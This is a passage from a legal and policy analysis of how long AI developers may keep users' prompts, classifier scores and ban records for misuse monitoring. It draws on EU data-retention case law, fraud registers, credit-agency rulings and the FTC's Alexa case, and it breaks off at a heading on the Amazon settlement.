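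Anti-laundering law also partly protects professional secrecy. Lawyers covered by the regulation generally do not have to report what they learn while advising a client on her legal position or representing her in court, unless they know she wants the advice in order to launder money. Anthropic's rule for covered models has no equivalent exception for a law firm's prompts.

The closer parallel is a bank's own fraud monitoring. Banks often rely on legitimate interests as the legal basis for this, as AI developers do for misuse monitoring. They may analyse how a customer types, which device she uses and where she is. The CNPD accepts that more data can help an algorithm learn, but considers it neither necessary nor proportionate to keep these data after an account closes if the bank found no fraud. By the same reasoning, a developer could monitor a user while she has an account but would have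 to delete the data when she leaves, unless it had confirmed misuse.

A proposed EU payments regulation may soon give fraud monitoring a statutory basis as well. The CNPD expects legal obligation to replace legitimate interests as the ground for the monitoring. The proposal would still bar payment companies from storing the data after the customer relationship ends.

### What AI laws require developers to keep

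No AI law in the EU, California or New York imposes a general duty to keep users' chats. The EU's AI Act comes closest, with rules on logs for high-risk systems. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or sort emergency patients by urgency. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk merely because someone could ask it for medical advice.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The article does not list the data to record for most systems, but it sets a minimum for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. That minimum includes the time of each use and the input data that led to a match.

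Article 19 requires the system's provider, the company that puts it on the market, to keep these logs for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep only the logs it controls, and other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

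The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Suppose a hospital uses a system built on Claude to sort emergency patients. A useful log would record when the system ran, what it recommended and whether a nurse overrode it. It might also need the prompt, because otherwise nobody could tell why the system had ranked a patient too low. But the hospital could keep that log on its own servers and Anthropic could keep nothing, so the act does not by itself require a model developer to override ZDR. A tool that only drafts patient letters would probably fall outside these rules.

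The other laws apply to developers of the most capable models and mainly concern documents about the models. The table compares them.

| Law or code | What must be kept | Does it reach user chats? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Event logs of high-risk systems, for at least six months | Sometimes, if the prompt is needed to trace what the system did |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Model documentation for ten years; records of serious incidents for at least five | Only chats that form part of an incident record |
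| California's SB 53 | Unredacted versions of safety documents published with redactions, for five years | No general duty; a chat may serve as evidence in an incident report |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly safety documentation, with incident reports to the state | No general duty; a chat may serve as evidence in an incident report |

The EU code is voluntary, though a company that signs it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act's binding duties. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should watch for serious risks after release. The code lists privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs as one example of how to do this, but developers choose the method.

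California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely, but the act sets a 72-hour deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks. The office will receive information about frontier models and their incidents, but nothing like the steady flow of reports that banks file on individual customers.

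An incident-reporting deadline may give a developer a reason to store chats, but it does not order the developer to keep everyone's conversations. Even if an American state law did order this, it would not satisfy the GDPR's legal obligation ground, because the obligation must come from the EU or a member state. For European users, a developer can therefore rely on legal obligation for the logs that Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act will require it to keep, and for specific demands under European law, but it needs another ground for the rest of its misuse monitoring.

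Some developers might welcome an equivalent of anti-money-laundering law because it would end arguments with users who object. But if the EU copied the banking model in full, developers would also face a fixed deletion date, a ban on commercial use of the data and regular inspection.

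## Fraud registers and credit files

Banks' payment records describe events, but some organisations also keep registers of people they suspect of fraud or consider a bad risk. An entry can prevent someone from getting a loan or a benefit years later, and the person may not know the entry exists. AI developers create similar entries when they store a classifier's score or a record that they banned an account.

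### ING's internal warning register

In June 2023, ING asked a Dutch couple about three payments they had made the year before: €500 to an Italian account, €270 to an account at another Dutch bank and €220 to a French account. The name of the person who received the €270 was on a sanctions list. The couple replied that the money was for relatives, to rent a holiday apartment, reach a brother in Turkey and buy designer clothes for their son, but they sent no documents. In October 2023, after five letters asking for details, ING told them it would end the relationship and had listed them in its internal warning register for eight years.

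The couple took the dispute to Kifid, the Dutch complaints body for financial services. In May 2025, Kifid ruled that ING could end the relationship, because Dutch anti-money-laundering law requires a bank to do so when it cannot complete its checks (Kifid, 2025). It also ruled that ING could list the couple. Kifid assessed the listing under legitimate interests and accepted that an unfinished check mattered to the bank's security and integrity.

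However, eight years was too long. ING had obtained the data through an anti-laundering check, so the five-year deletion rule for that data also applied to the register entry. Kifid saw no reason to go below five years, because the entry had effects only within ING and the couple could still open accounts elsewhere.

The reduction may be smaller than it looks. Kifid ordered ING to count five years from either the payments or the actual end of the relationship. If ING counts from the payments, the entry would expire by June 2027. But ING postponed ending the relationship during the complaint, so if it counts from that date, the entry could last until at least 2030. ING's original period would have ended in 2031.

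The entry stated that the couple had not explained the payments well enough or supplied documents, and that this raised the risk of terrorist financing. Anyone with the letters can check the first claim. The second is an inference, and a serious one given how small the payments were, although ING also had the sanctions match and considered the couple's explanations contradictory. Kifid stressed that the bank was not accusing the couple of a crime, but an employee who finds the entry in 2029 may not realise that.

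The couple at least had a fair chance to contest the listing. ING told them about it and how long it would last, and Kifid paused the case so that they could send more documents, but they sent none. They had chosen a non-binding procedure, so neither side could enforce the ruling, but the news report *Kifid sets limit* (2025) predicted that it would guide similar complaints.

Fraud registers can keep a listing for more than five years. In August 2025, the complaints body Kifid rejected a claim against an eight-year listing for suspected mortgage fraud, which ING had placed in internal and external registers after an investigation (*Uitspraak 2025-0657*, 2025). No anti-laundering statute sets a retention period for AI developers, but the reasoning in the couple's case applies to them quite naturally: a company that has to delete the data behind a suspicion should also delete its record of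 the suspicion.

### The Dutch tax authority's fraud list

From November 2013 until February 2020, the Dutch tax authority ran a database called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or fraud signalling facility. It listed people who had committed fraud and people merely suspected of it. The entries came from anonymous tips, the police, municipalities and algorithms that picked out suspicious tax returns and benefit claims. Dutch journalists revealed the database in February 2020, when it held about half a million entries on at least 244,273 people.

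The Dutch data protection authority's investigation report, *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021), identified five stated purposes for the list, including registering fraud signals, spotting trends and collecting other information that might be relevant. These purposes were too vague for staff to know what belonged on the list. Until early 2018, staff added taxpayers in bulk even after the department concerned had stopped using those entries.

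Many entries were also wrong. During bulk imports, staff ticked the "fraud" box by default, although nobody had established fraud. One employee said that the department corrected about 80% of the returns it handled in this process, but conceded that an incorrect return is not necessarily fraudulent. Staff also registered tips they doubted. Another employee said that when someone reported a neighbour's big car, colleagues thought nine times out of ten that the suspicion was untrue.

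Two of the three departments that used the list generally did not record the results of their investigations in it, so a suspicion stayed on the list even if they investigated it and found no fraud. An AI developer would repeat this mistake if a reviewer cleared a chat in one system while the flag remained in another.

The tax authority first told the regulator that it should have destroyed entries after seven years, then argued that the limit for most of them was twelve years. The regulator found a breach under either rule, because some entries dated from 2000. The software couldn't properly erase entries. When a senior employee "deleted" one, the system moved it where ordinary users couldn't see it.

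A listing could contribute to closer checks, a less favourable tax assessment or the refusal of a healthcare, rent or childcare benefit, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), the decision that imposed the fines. The tax authority automatically rejected some requests for payment plans and debt settlements because the person was on the list. The list also included hundreds of children. The regulator also noted that staff had used foreign nationality and donations to mosques as signs of fraud risk, with no reasonable and objective justification.

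People could not contest entries they did not know about, and the tax authority did not disclose the entries even when people asked to see their data. After the scandal, it began sending letters to people on the list. By early 2022, about 200,000 people had received one, but only about 100,000 had learned why they were listed. The finance minister said that if the tax authority did not know the reason, it would tell them so.

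In April 2022 the regulator fined the minister €3.7 million for six violations, which EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* describes in English. The largest fine, €1 million, was for having no legal ground to process the data. The fines for vague purposes and inaccurate entries were €750,000 each, with €500,000 for weak security and €450,000 for failing to consult the ministry's own privacy officer in time. The regulator reduced the fine for keeping data too long by €500,000, to €250,000, because that violation overlapped with the missing legal ground. The minister accepted the findings.

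Not all of this applies to AI developers. The tax authority needed a precise law for such an intrusive list, whereas a company can rely on legitimate interests if it passes the balancing test. Taxpayers also cannot switch to another tax authority. But a developer must follow the same GDPR rules on accuracy, storage and purpose, and its list would probably break them too if nobody corrected the entries.

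### SCHUFA and discharged debts

Keeping an accurate entry can become unlawful over time. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, copied entries from the public insolvency register about people whom a court had released from their remaining debts. The public register deletes these entries after six months, but SCHUFA kept its copies for three years, under an industry code that the data protection regulator had approved.

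Courts discharged the debts of two people, one in December 2020 and the other in March 2021. Both asked SCHUFA to delete its records of the discharges. SCHUFA refused, and the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse sided with it. The two people sued the state, and the case reached the EU Court of Justice.

In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the CJEU accepted that lenders have a legitimate interest in checking creditworthiness. But a discharge from debt is meant to let the debtor take part in economic life again, and credit agencies would defeat that aim if they kept counting the discharge against her. When German lawmakers set a six-month limit for the public register, they decided that the debtor's interests prevail after that. SCHUFA therefore could not rely on legitimate interests to keep the data longer. Nor could it rely on its approved industry code, because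 such a code cannot loosen the GDPR's conditions.

The court left the German judges to decide whether SCHUFA needed its own copy during the first six months, when lenders could consult the public register. Even if SCHUFA did need one, a person could object, and SCHUFA would then have to erase the entry unless it proved overriding grounds, which the court expected only in exceptional cases. An agency must erase unlawfully processed data as soon as possible, even if no one has objected.

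The judgment came in December 2023, the month the first applicant's three years were due to end anyway. Someone being harmed now by a wrong or outdated entry therefore needs a quick appeal to the organisation that holds it, as well as the right to go to court.

German courts have since limited the ruling. heise's *Credit data storage* describes the case of a man who paid three debts late, one of them by 21 months. An appeal court in Cologne awarded him €500 because SCHUFA had not deleted the entries once he paid. In December 2025 the Federal Court of Justice overturned that decision because SCHUFA had received the data directly from his creditors rather than from a public register. It approved of a newer code that generally allows storage for three years after payment. The period falls to 18 months for a single debt paid within 100 days if the person has no other insolvency or debtor-register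 entries. Anyone can also argue that special circumstances justify a shorter period.

A misuse-monitoring log is closer to the creditors' reports than to the insolvency register, since there is no public register of chatbot misuse to set a maximum retention period. The German cases show the kind of argument a developer would need. In *Endurteil v. 16.07.2025* (2025), the regional court LG Nürnberg-Fürth accepted a three-year retention period because statistics showed that people who had defaulted remained more likely to default again. AI developers have not published comparable figures on banned users.

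### Scores that outlast the conversation

Anthropic may keep the score for the nurse's flagged question about a sedative for up to seven years, five years longer than it may keep the text. If she disputes the score after the text is deleted, the reviewer will see only a number and cannot tell whether she asked a professional question or planned a poisoning. Anthropic also could not run the exchange through a newer, better classifier that might have cleared her.

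The developer could argue that the score is accurate because the classifier did produce it. In that narrow sense, much of the Dutch list was accurate too, since someone had sent in each tip. The problem arises when an organisation treats the entry as evidence about the person. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, someone who disputes the accuracy of their data can have its use restricted while the company verifies it, but a company that has deleted the text has nothing to verify the score against.

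Keeping a long history of scores also puts people who use a chatbot often at a disadvantage. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless chat in 1,000. A nurse who has ten harmless chats a day would collect about seven wrong flags in two years and about 26 in seven years. Someone who uses the chatbot once a week would most likely collect none. Software that added up past flags would rank the nurse as far more dangerous. The developer could divide the flags by the number of chats, but her rate would still be high if questions about medicines trigger the classifier more often than questions about other subjects.

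EU law may also restrict automated bans. CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) summarises a second SCHUFA ruling, issued on the same day as the retention judgment. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision, prohibited in principle, if lenders give the score a determining role. A developer that automatically bans people mainly because of a stored score could face the same finding, if losing the account affects them significantly enough.

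The person can also ask for an explanation. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) discusses an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, even though her credit score was good. The EU court held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used her data. A developer with only a score could describe its classifier in general terms but could not explain what in the nurse's chat had triggered it.

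Keeping the text for seven years would solve this problem but create a worse one, because most flagged chats may be harmless. It would be better to delete the score along with the text, unless a reviewer has confirmed misuse before then. Developers may have good uses for old scores, such as tracking whether a classifier is improving, but they don't need to know whose scores they were.

### What a ban record needs to contain

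If a developer deleted all its data on banned users, someone who had used a chatbot to run scams could wait for the deletion date and sign up again with the same phone number. This is a good reason to keep a record of the ban. But the developer needs only enough data to recognise the person and know why it banned them, which is much less than the conversation.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) accepted in *Zulässigkeit der Übermittlung der Positivdaten durch einen Mobilfunkdiensteanbieter an die SCHUFA* (2025) that fraud prevention can justify a mobile phone provider giving the credit agency SCHUFA the details needed to match a customer's identity, plus the fact that a contract has started or ended. The law firm Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2025) reports that the court saw no milder method that would work as well. Those customers had done nothing wrong, so the case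 for a similarly small record about a confirmed offender should be stronger.

A minimum ban record could contain the following.

| Item | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|
| Coded versions of the phone number, email address or payment card | To recognise a new account by the same person |
| Date of the ban and the rule broken | To apply the right period |
| One or two sentences on what the reviewer found | To let someone reassess the ban after the text is gone |
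| Date of the notice and the result of any appeal | To show that the user could contest the ban |
| Deletion date | To stop the ban from becoming permanent by default |

The developer should code the identifiers with a secret key. Without one, anyone who stole the list could run every possible phone number through the same formula and see which ones matched. The coded list is still personal data even with a key.

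The order of events matters as much as the contents. A reviewer should first confirm the misuse, then the developer should tell the user and give her, say, 60 days to appeal. The developer may sometimes have to delay the notice, for example if telling a suspect would compromise an investigation. It should keep the chat text until it has decided any appeal, then delete it unless it has another lawful reason to keep it, such as a legal claim. The summary is weaker evidence than the chat, but a person wrote it after reading the chat, and the user had a chance to correct it.

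Such a record would not stop everyone, since professional criminals can buy new phone numbers. Phone companies also reassign old numbers, so the developer may block an innocent person who has inherited one from a banned user. That person needs a human to appeal to. Adding internet addresses and device details would catch more returning offenders, but it would also catch people who share a hospital's network or a family computer with an offender.

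How long the record lasts should depend on what the person did and how likely they are to try again. The German code's shorter period for a single, quickly paid debt is a reasonable model. A first ban for spam should likewise expire well before a ban for a confirmed attempt to poison someone. Kifid accepted five years for the couple partly because the listing stayed within ING. If AI developers began to share their ban lists, one company's mistake could shut a user out of several services, and five years would be much harder to justify.

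## Telephone, internet and passenger records

A fraud register lists people who are already under suspicion. Governments have also ordered phone companies, internet providers and airlines to keep or hand over records of all their customers, so that investigators can check a suspect's past activity once one emerges. Since 2014 the EU Court of Justice has ruled repeatedly on when a state may do this. A developer that stores every prompt for 30 days to find a few abusers applies the same principle without a government order.

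### General and targeted retention

The telephone and internet cases concern metadata, which is information about a communication other than its content. *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025), divides metadata into three kinds. Subscriber data identifies the customer, traffic data shows who contacted whom and when, and location data shows where the device was.

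Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002, a provider must erase or anonymise traffic data once it no longer needs them to carry the communication, with exceptions for purposes such as billing. Member states may pass laws that depart from this rule to protect national security, fight crime or prevent unauthorised use of the network, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate.

A data retention law can order general retention, which covers all or nearly all users, or targeted retention, which covers only certain people, places or periods. For example, a general order could require keeping every customer's call records for a year, while a targeted order could cover only the records of people under investigation or of phones used at an airport.

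### The judgments from 2014 to 2024

The EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006 required providers to keep all traffic and location data for between six months and two years, for use against serious crime. The EU's Court of Justice annulled it in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). The court accepted the directive's aim and noted that it did not give access to what people had said. But the court objected that the directive covered people with no link to crime, made no exception for professional secrecy, did not require independent approval of access, and gave no objective criteria for choosing the retention period.

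Several states had similar laws of their own. Sweden required providers to store data for six months, and Britain could require up to twelve. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the court held that EU law bars general retention of traffic and location data for fighting crime. States could order targeted retention to fight serious crime, but providers had to keep the data in the EU and destroy them when the retention period ended. Authorities also had to notify people whose data they had accessed, once notice would no longer endanger the investigation.

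In *La Quadrature du Net*, the CJEU (2020) ruled on French and Belgian laws that required providers to keep all users' traffic and location data for a year. It allowed such general retention only while a state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. The legal scholar Robinson (2023) wrote that the court accepted this "through gritted teeth". To fight serious crime, a state could require providers to keep everyone's IP addresses. It could also order a provider to preserve data that it already holds and would otherwise delete, which is called a quick freeze.

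Germany tried to satisfy the court by requiring providers to keep less data for less time. Its law required them to store location data for four weeks and other traffic data for ten weeks. It excluded content, email data and the websites people visited. Providers had to encrypt the data, store them apart from their ordinary systems, involve two authorised people in every access and log each access. Two providers, SpaceNet and Telekom Deutschland, challenged the requirement to store the data.

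The CJEU still ruled against the German law in *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v SpaceNet AG and Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2022). Even a few weeks of call and location data could reveal someone's home, movements, habits and social circle, which the court considered no less sensitive than the content of their communications. The law's security measures were not enough, because storing data and accessing it are separate intrusions and each needs its own justification. Strict rules about who may read the data therefore cannot justify storing everyone's data.

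That reasoning is awkward for AI developers, whose defence of prompt logs relies heavily on short retention, encryption and a small number of reviewers.

The court was more lenient in a 2024 case about Hadopi, France's anti-piracy authority. According to heise online's *Copyright infringements*, a 2010 decree let Hadopi ask telecoms operators who was behind an IP address, so it could warn the suspected pirate. Four civil rights organisations challenged the decree. Ordinary copyright infringement is not serious crime, so the 2020 judgment seemed to rule out keeping everyone's IP addresses for this purpose.

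In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), the full Court of Justice of the EU allowed general retention of IP addresses, provided that nobody could use the stored data to draw precise conclusions about a person's private life. The state must guarantee a "genuinely watertight separation" between IP addresses, identity data and other traffic and location data, and have it checked regularly.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* describes it as a partial departure from the court's strict approach. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) reports that some commentators see a turnaround and others a ruling confined to its facts. The safest reading is probably that the court relaxed the rule for one type of data under one storage arrangement.

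### Which aims permit which data

The judgments form a ladder. The more important the aim, the more revealing the data that a state may require providers to keep.

| Aim | What providers may have to keep about everyone | What they may have to keep about selected people or places | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | All traffic and location data, during a serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable | The same data, for people who pose a threat | A court or independent body must be able to review the retention order and make a binding decision |
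| Serious crime | IP addresses and basic identity data | Traffic and location data, through targeted retention or a quick freeze | A court must be able to review a freeze order; a court or independent body must approve access to traffic and location data in advance |
| Ordinary crime | Basic identity data, and IP addresses under watertight separation | No traffic or location data that reveal private life | Prior approval only if access could reveal precise details of private life |

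Authorities may use stored data only for the aim that justified storing them or for a more important one. If a provider kept location data because of a terrorist threat, for example, the police may not use them to solve a burglary.

In *SpaceNet*, the European Commission argued that the court should treat particularly serious crime like a threat to national security. The court refused, because crime is a permanent risk, whereas a national security threat must arise from concrete circumstances. States can stretch the national security exception. France's public prosecutor has continuously affirmed such a threat since 1994, and French courts have accepted general data retention on that basis.

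AI developers could turn a similar exception into a rule. A company might justify storing all prompts by citing the danger that someone will use its model to build a biological weapon, then cite the same danger every year without saying what has changed or what would end the storage.

Targeted retention is a more promising approach for developers. The court allows a state to collect data on everyone who uses a phone in a high-risk area or a strategic place such as an airport, without suspecting anyone in particular. Anthropic's 30-day rule for its most capable models similarly applies to everyone who uses certain models and does not cover other business traffic. But the court requires objective evidence of the risk and requires states to redraw the area when circumstances change. A rule for "the most capable models" stops being targeted if nearly everyone comes to use those models.

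### Independent review before access

Prior review means that before investigators see the data, someone outside the investigation decides whether they may. The reviewer must be a court or an independent administrative body. In urgent cases, the review can take place after access. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), an Estonian case, the EU Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs the investigation is not independent enough to approve access.

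AI developers generally have no equivalent of independent prior review. The same company decides what its classifier looks for, reads the chats it flags and suspends the accounts. A judge could not realistically approve every reading for a service with hundreds of thousands of flags a month, and the court does not require prior review for minor intrusions.

The anti-piracy judgment suggests a compromise. The court let Hadopi make its first requests for a person's identity without prior approval, but required approval once repeated requests about the same person could build up a revealing picture. A developer could likewise let a reviewer read one flagged exchange without approval, but require it before the reviewer opens the rest of the account's history. The person who gives approval should not work for the team that enforces the usage rules, and an outside auditor should check a sample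 of the decisions.

### Six months of everyone's passenger records

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send passenger name records to a national unit in each member state. The records include itineraries, contact and payment details, and baggage information. The unit checks them against databases and preset criteria, partly to find people the police did not already suspect. *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* explains that the directive set a storage period of five years, with identifying details masked after six months.

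Belgium also applied the system to flights within the EU and to trains, road transport and ships. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the law. The CJEU (2022) left the directive in force but interpreted it so narrowly that it changed how the system works.

The court divided storage into two stages. In the first, which lasts six months, the unit may keep every covered passenger's records, even without any sign of wrongdoing. The court accepted this because the unit needs time to run searches that could identify people who were not yet under suspicion.

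After six months, the unit may keep a passenger's record only if objective evidence suggests that the passenger may present a risk of terrorism or serious crime linked, at least indirectly, to air travel. The court's example was a "verified positive match", a computer result that a person has checked. In such cases, the unit may keep the record for up to five years. For other passengers, the court found no connection between the record and the aim of fighting these crimes that could justify keeping it beyond six months, even in masked form.

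According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, authorities may process passenger records further after a passenger arrives or departs only if an independent body has found objective evidence that supports a reasonable suspicion of involvement in serious crime.

The court also stopped Belgium from using the records for border control and from merging them with other travel data in a database open to other uses. For travel within the EU, a state may collect passenger records for every journey only if it faces a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat. Otherwise it must select particular routes, travel patterns, airports or stations based on specific indications, and review the selection regularly.

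The court accepted keeping passenger records for six months but rejected keeping phone locations for four weeks, probably because phone data reveal more. Most people fly only occasionally, whereas their phones record where they are and whom they contact every day. The more often someone uses a chatbot, the more their prompt log resembles phone records rather than passenger records.

### The two-stage rule for a prompt log

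The passenger rule translates quite neatly into a rule for misuse-monitoring logs.

| Passenger records | Equivalent for a prompt log |
|---|---|
| Everyone's records for six months | All prompts and outputs for a short window, long enough to run the necessary searches |
| A person verifies an automated match | A reviewer reads a flagged exchange before the window closes |
| Up to five years if objective material indicates a risk | Longer storage only if the reviewer finds evidence of serious misuse, with a fixed maximum |
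| Use only against terrorism and serious crime | Use only against serious harms that the developer has named in advance |
| No database that mixes in other records and purposes | No merging with advertising, billing or training data |

Suppose a classifier flags the nurse's question about a sedative on 1 December 2026, and the developer has a 30-day retention period. A reviewer reads the chat on 10 December and sees an ordinary professional question. The developer deletes the chat on 31 December, along with the unflagged chats from 1 December. If the reviewer had found a credible plan to poison a patient, the developer could have kept the chat longer.

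If nobody reviews the chat by 31 December, the developer should normally delete it, because a classifier's flag is not a verified match and a busy review team is not a good reason to keep an unread chat longer. A developer could reasonably object that this lets a criminal escape whenever there is a backlog. Reviewing the most serious flags first, and allowing a short extension for those still unreviewed, could address most of that concern.

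In the earlier hypothetical example, a company that kept only the chats a reviewer still suspected would hold about 420,000 after two years, instead of 7.3 million. Most of the 420,000 would still be harmless.

Anthropic's launch wording for covered models had roughly the same structure as the passenger rule, which depends on verification. The later wording drops that verification, so a flag alone can extend storage.

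The court tied the first stage to the searches that investigators needed to make, so developers should not simply copy its six months. A developer whose classifier scans each prompt within seconds needs a separate reason for the rest of the period, such as detecting slow campaigns.

### Whether the cases apply to a private log

None of these judgments binds an AI developer directly, because they concern laws that require companies to keep or hand over data. The confidentiality rules in the ePrivacy Directive cover services that carry communications between people. An ordinary chatbot probably falls outside them, since the user exchanges text with the company's own software. A developer that keeps a log must instead meet the GDPR's balancing test for private organisations.

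A private developer's log can reasonably be judged less strictly than records a state requires. When a state orders every phone company to keep records, a customer cannot avoid this by changing provider, whereas a chatbot user can switch to a developer with different terms or run an open model on her own computer. The developer also cannot arrest her, and the worst it can usually do by itself is close her account. Even the ePrivacy Directive lets phone companies process some traffic data to detect fraud.

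On the other hand, the log contains content. The court annulled the 2006 directive and rejected the German law even though neither covered content. A law that required the retention of everyone's conversations would face a more basic objection than either.

German lawmakers also gave special protection to calls to registered helplines for people in psychological or social crisis, excluding even the metadata from retention. About 1,300 organisations were on the register. People now take similar problems to chatbots, and a conversation about suicide or abuse is more likely than most to trigger a safety classifier. It would be hard to write an equivalent exception for a misuse log, because someone in distress and someone planning to harm another person can use the same words. At the least, a developer could review such chats quickly and keep them out of long-term storage unless they reveal a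 threat to someone else.

Users may also have little choice. Many developers keep logs for about 30 days, so switching developers may change little. A nurse whose hospital chose the software has no choice at work.

The strongest reason to apply the cases is that authorities can demand data that a company has kept. Most member states let investigators use data that providers hold for commercial reasons, and some states without a broader retention law have relied on such data. Police in Portugal can obtain some computer metadata kept for purely commercial purposes when they investigate ordinary offences, according to Mildebrath and González Vidal. They can generally obtain data that the law requires providers to keep only if the offence is serious or was committed by telephone.

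Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has also let authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to produce or preserve electronic evidence. It is unclear how far the regulation covers chatbots. But where authorities can obtain a company's logs, those logs could include records that the state could not lawfully have required the company to create.

In *SpaceNet*, the court held that strict access rules do not justify the storage itself. This weakens the argument that a developer could tighten access to its logs instead of shortening them, though tighter access would help. The judgments do not decide the GDPR balance, but they should weigh in it, especially when the log covers all users, holds full text for a long time and applies to people who cannot realistically go elsewhere.

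### A pending case on fraud and network misuse

A Belgian case now before the EU Court of Justice is closer to misuse monitoring. A 2022 law governs how telecoms providers keep certain traffic and location data to combat fraud, malicious use of their networks and security breaches. Belgium's constitutional court asked whether it is compatible with EU law.

In his opinion of 3 September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, would extend the reasoning of the anti-piracy judgment to all traffic and location data, according to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). A state could then allow general retention for these purposes if the retention was strictly necessary and if watertight separation prevented anyone from combining the different types of data throughout the storage period. The European Data Protection Board had taken the opposite view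 in 2024, that the anti-piracy judgment could not justify wider retention of such data.

Szpunar still considered the Belgian law unlawful. It did not require real separation, and in some circumstances it let providers decide which data they needed and extend the storage period themselves. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

If the court follows him, developers will gain only a limited argument. They could store account details, network addresses and prompts in separate systems and reconnect them only after a reviewer confirms misuse. But one long chat can reveal a user's job, illness and marriage without any other data. Developers also want logs to connect many requests from one person, which watertight separation would prevent.

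Szpunar's objection to providers' discretion is more directly relevant to AI developers, who choose what to log and can extend the retention period by editing a help page. The rules here come from a contract rather than a statute, but users have the same problem of not knowing in advance what the company will keep.

When the EU has let private companies monitor the content of messages, it has limited them to looking for a particular crime. In July 2026 it renewed a temporary law that lets online services resume voluntary detection of child sexual abuse material, as EUbusiness' *EU Council renews interim measure to detect child sexual abuse online* (2026) reported. The law lasts until 2028, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). A developer would need much broader permission to search all private messages for breaches of its usage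 policy.

### Plans for a new retention law

The EU has had no common data-retention law since 2014, and the European Commission is considering a replacement. It began collecting evidence in May 2025 and planned to finish its impact assessment in early 2026, with a possible proposal by the end of June. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the Commission had not published the assessment, and that a proposal had become less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations.

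Most governments support or are open to EU rules, and most want data stored for about a year and never less than six months. Many consider targeted retention inadequate, which conflicts with the court's position. Germany's cabinet has separately adopted a narrower proposal that would require internet access providers to store IP addresses for three months. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, opposes a new EU law and wants the Commission to act against states whose existing laws break the court's rules.

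The evidence on effectiveness is limited. A 2020 study for the Commission found that police could not provide reliable statistics on how often retained data had been decisive. A 2026 academic study of 11 member states reported that crime fell after they introduced retention, but the drop took at least a year to appear. The effect seemed to come more from deterrence than from arrests. If that is right, telling users about a log may matter as much as how long it is kept. But lawful users may censor themselves when they know someone could read their words, and the court counts that effect against retention.

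Figures on the age of the data are more useful for setting a retention period. According to the Commission's 2011 evaluation, about 70% of the data were no more than three months old when the police first asked for them, and about 90% were no more than six months old. These figures partly reflect what was available, since investigators cannot obtain data that a provider has deleted. They still give some basis for comparing a retention period of three months with one of two years.

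A new law could eventually apply to those developers. An expert group the Commission set up in 2023 recommended covering "service providers of any kind that could provide access to electronic evidence". The European Data Protection Board warned that such a broad duty could amount to mass surveillance. The plans concern metadata, so such a law could require a developer to keep account details or connection times, but not the text of prompts.

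## Deletion overridden in the United States: Alexa recordings and ChatGPT logs

The United States has no general federal right to have personal data erased. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, can still pursue a company that keeps data after promising to delete it. It pursued Amazon for keeping children's conversations with its voice assistant, Alexa, after parents had asked the company to delete them. But a court can also order a company to keep data that it promised to delete. Two years after the Amazon case, a federal court made OpenAI keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted.

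### What Amazon kept

When someone speaks to Alexa, Amazon saves a recording and a transcript. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), which the Justice Department filed on the agency's behalf, alleged that Amazon kept both indefinitely by default, even if the person had not used the account for years. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles.

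Amazon told parents they could delete their children's recordings at any time. Until mid-2019, however, it deleted only the audio and kept the transcripts, which it continued to use to improve Alexa. The transcript disappeared from the parent's screen along with the play button, so parents had good reason to think Amazon had deleted the transcript too.

Amazon also kept location data that users of the Alexa app had asked it to delete, because some copies were in secondary storage that deletion requests did not reach. It discovered the problem in February 2018, wrongly treated it as fixed that October, and was still finding deletion errors in early 2022. For about a year, 30,000 employees had access to users' voice recordings, and roughly half of them did not need it for their work.

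Amazon gave three reasons for keeping children's recordings: answering their requests, letting parents review them, and improving speech recognition. The government considered each reason separately. Answering a request required the recording for only a few seconds. Parents might want to listen later, but neither that nor improving speech recognition required keeping recordings forever. The same method works for misuse-monitoring logs. A developer that keeps a chat to detect slow misuse campaigns, handle appeals and improve a classifier should be able to say how long it needs the chat for each purpose.

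### The $25 million settlement

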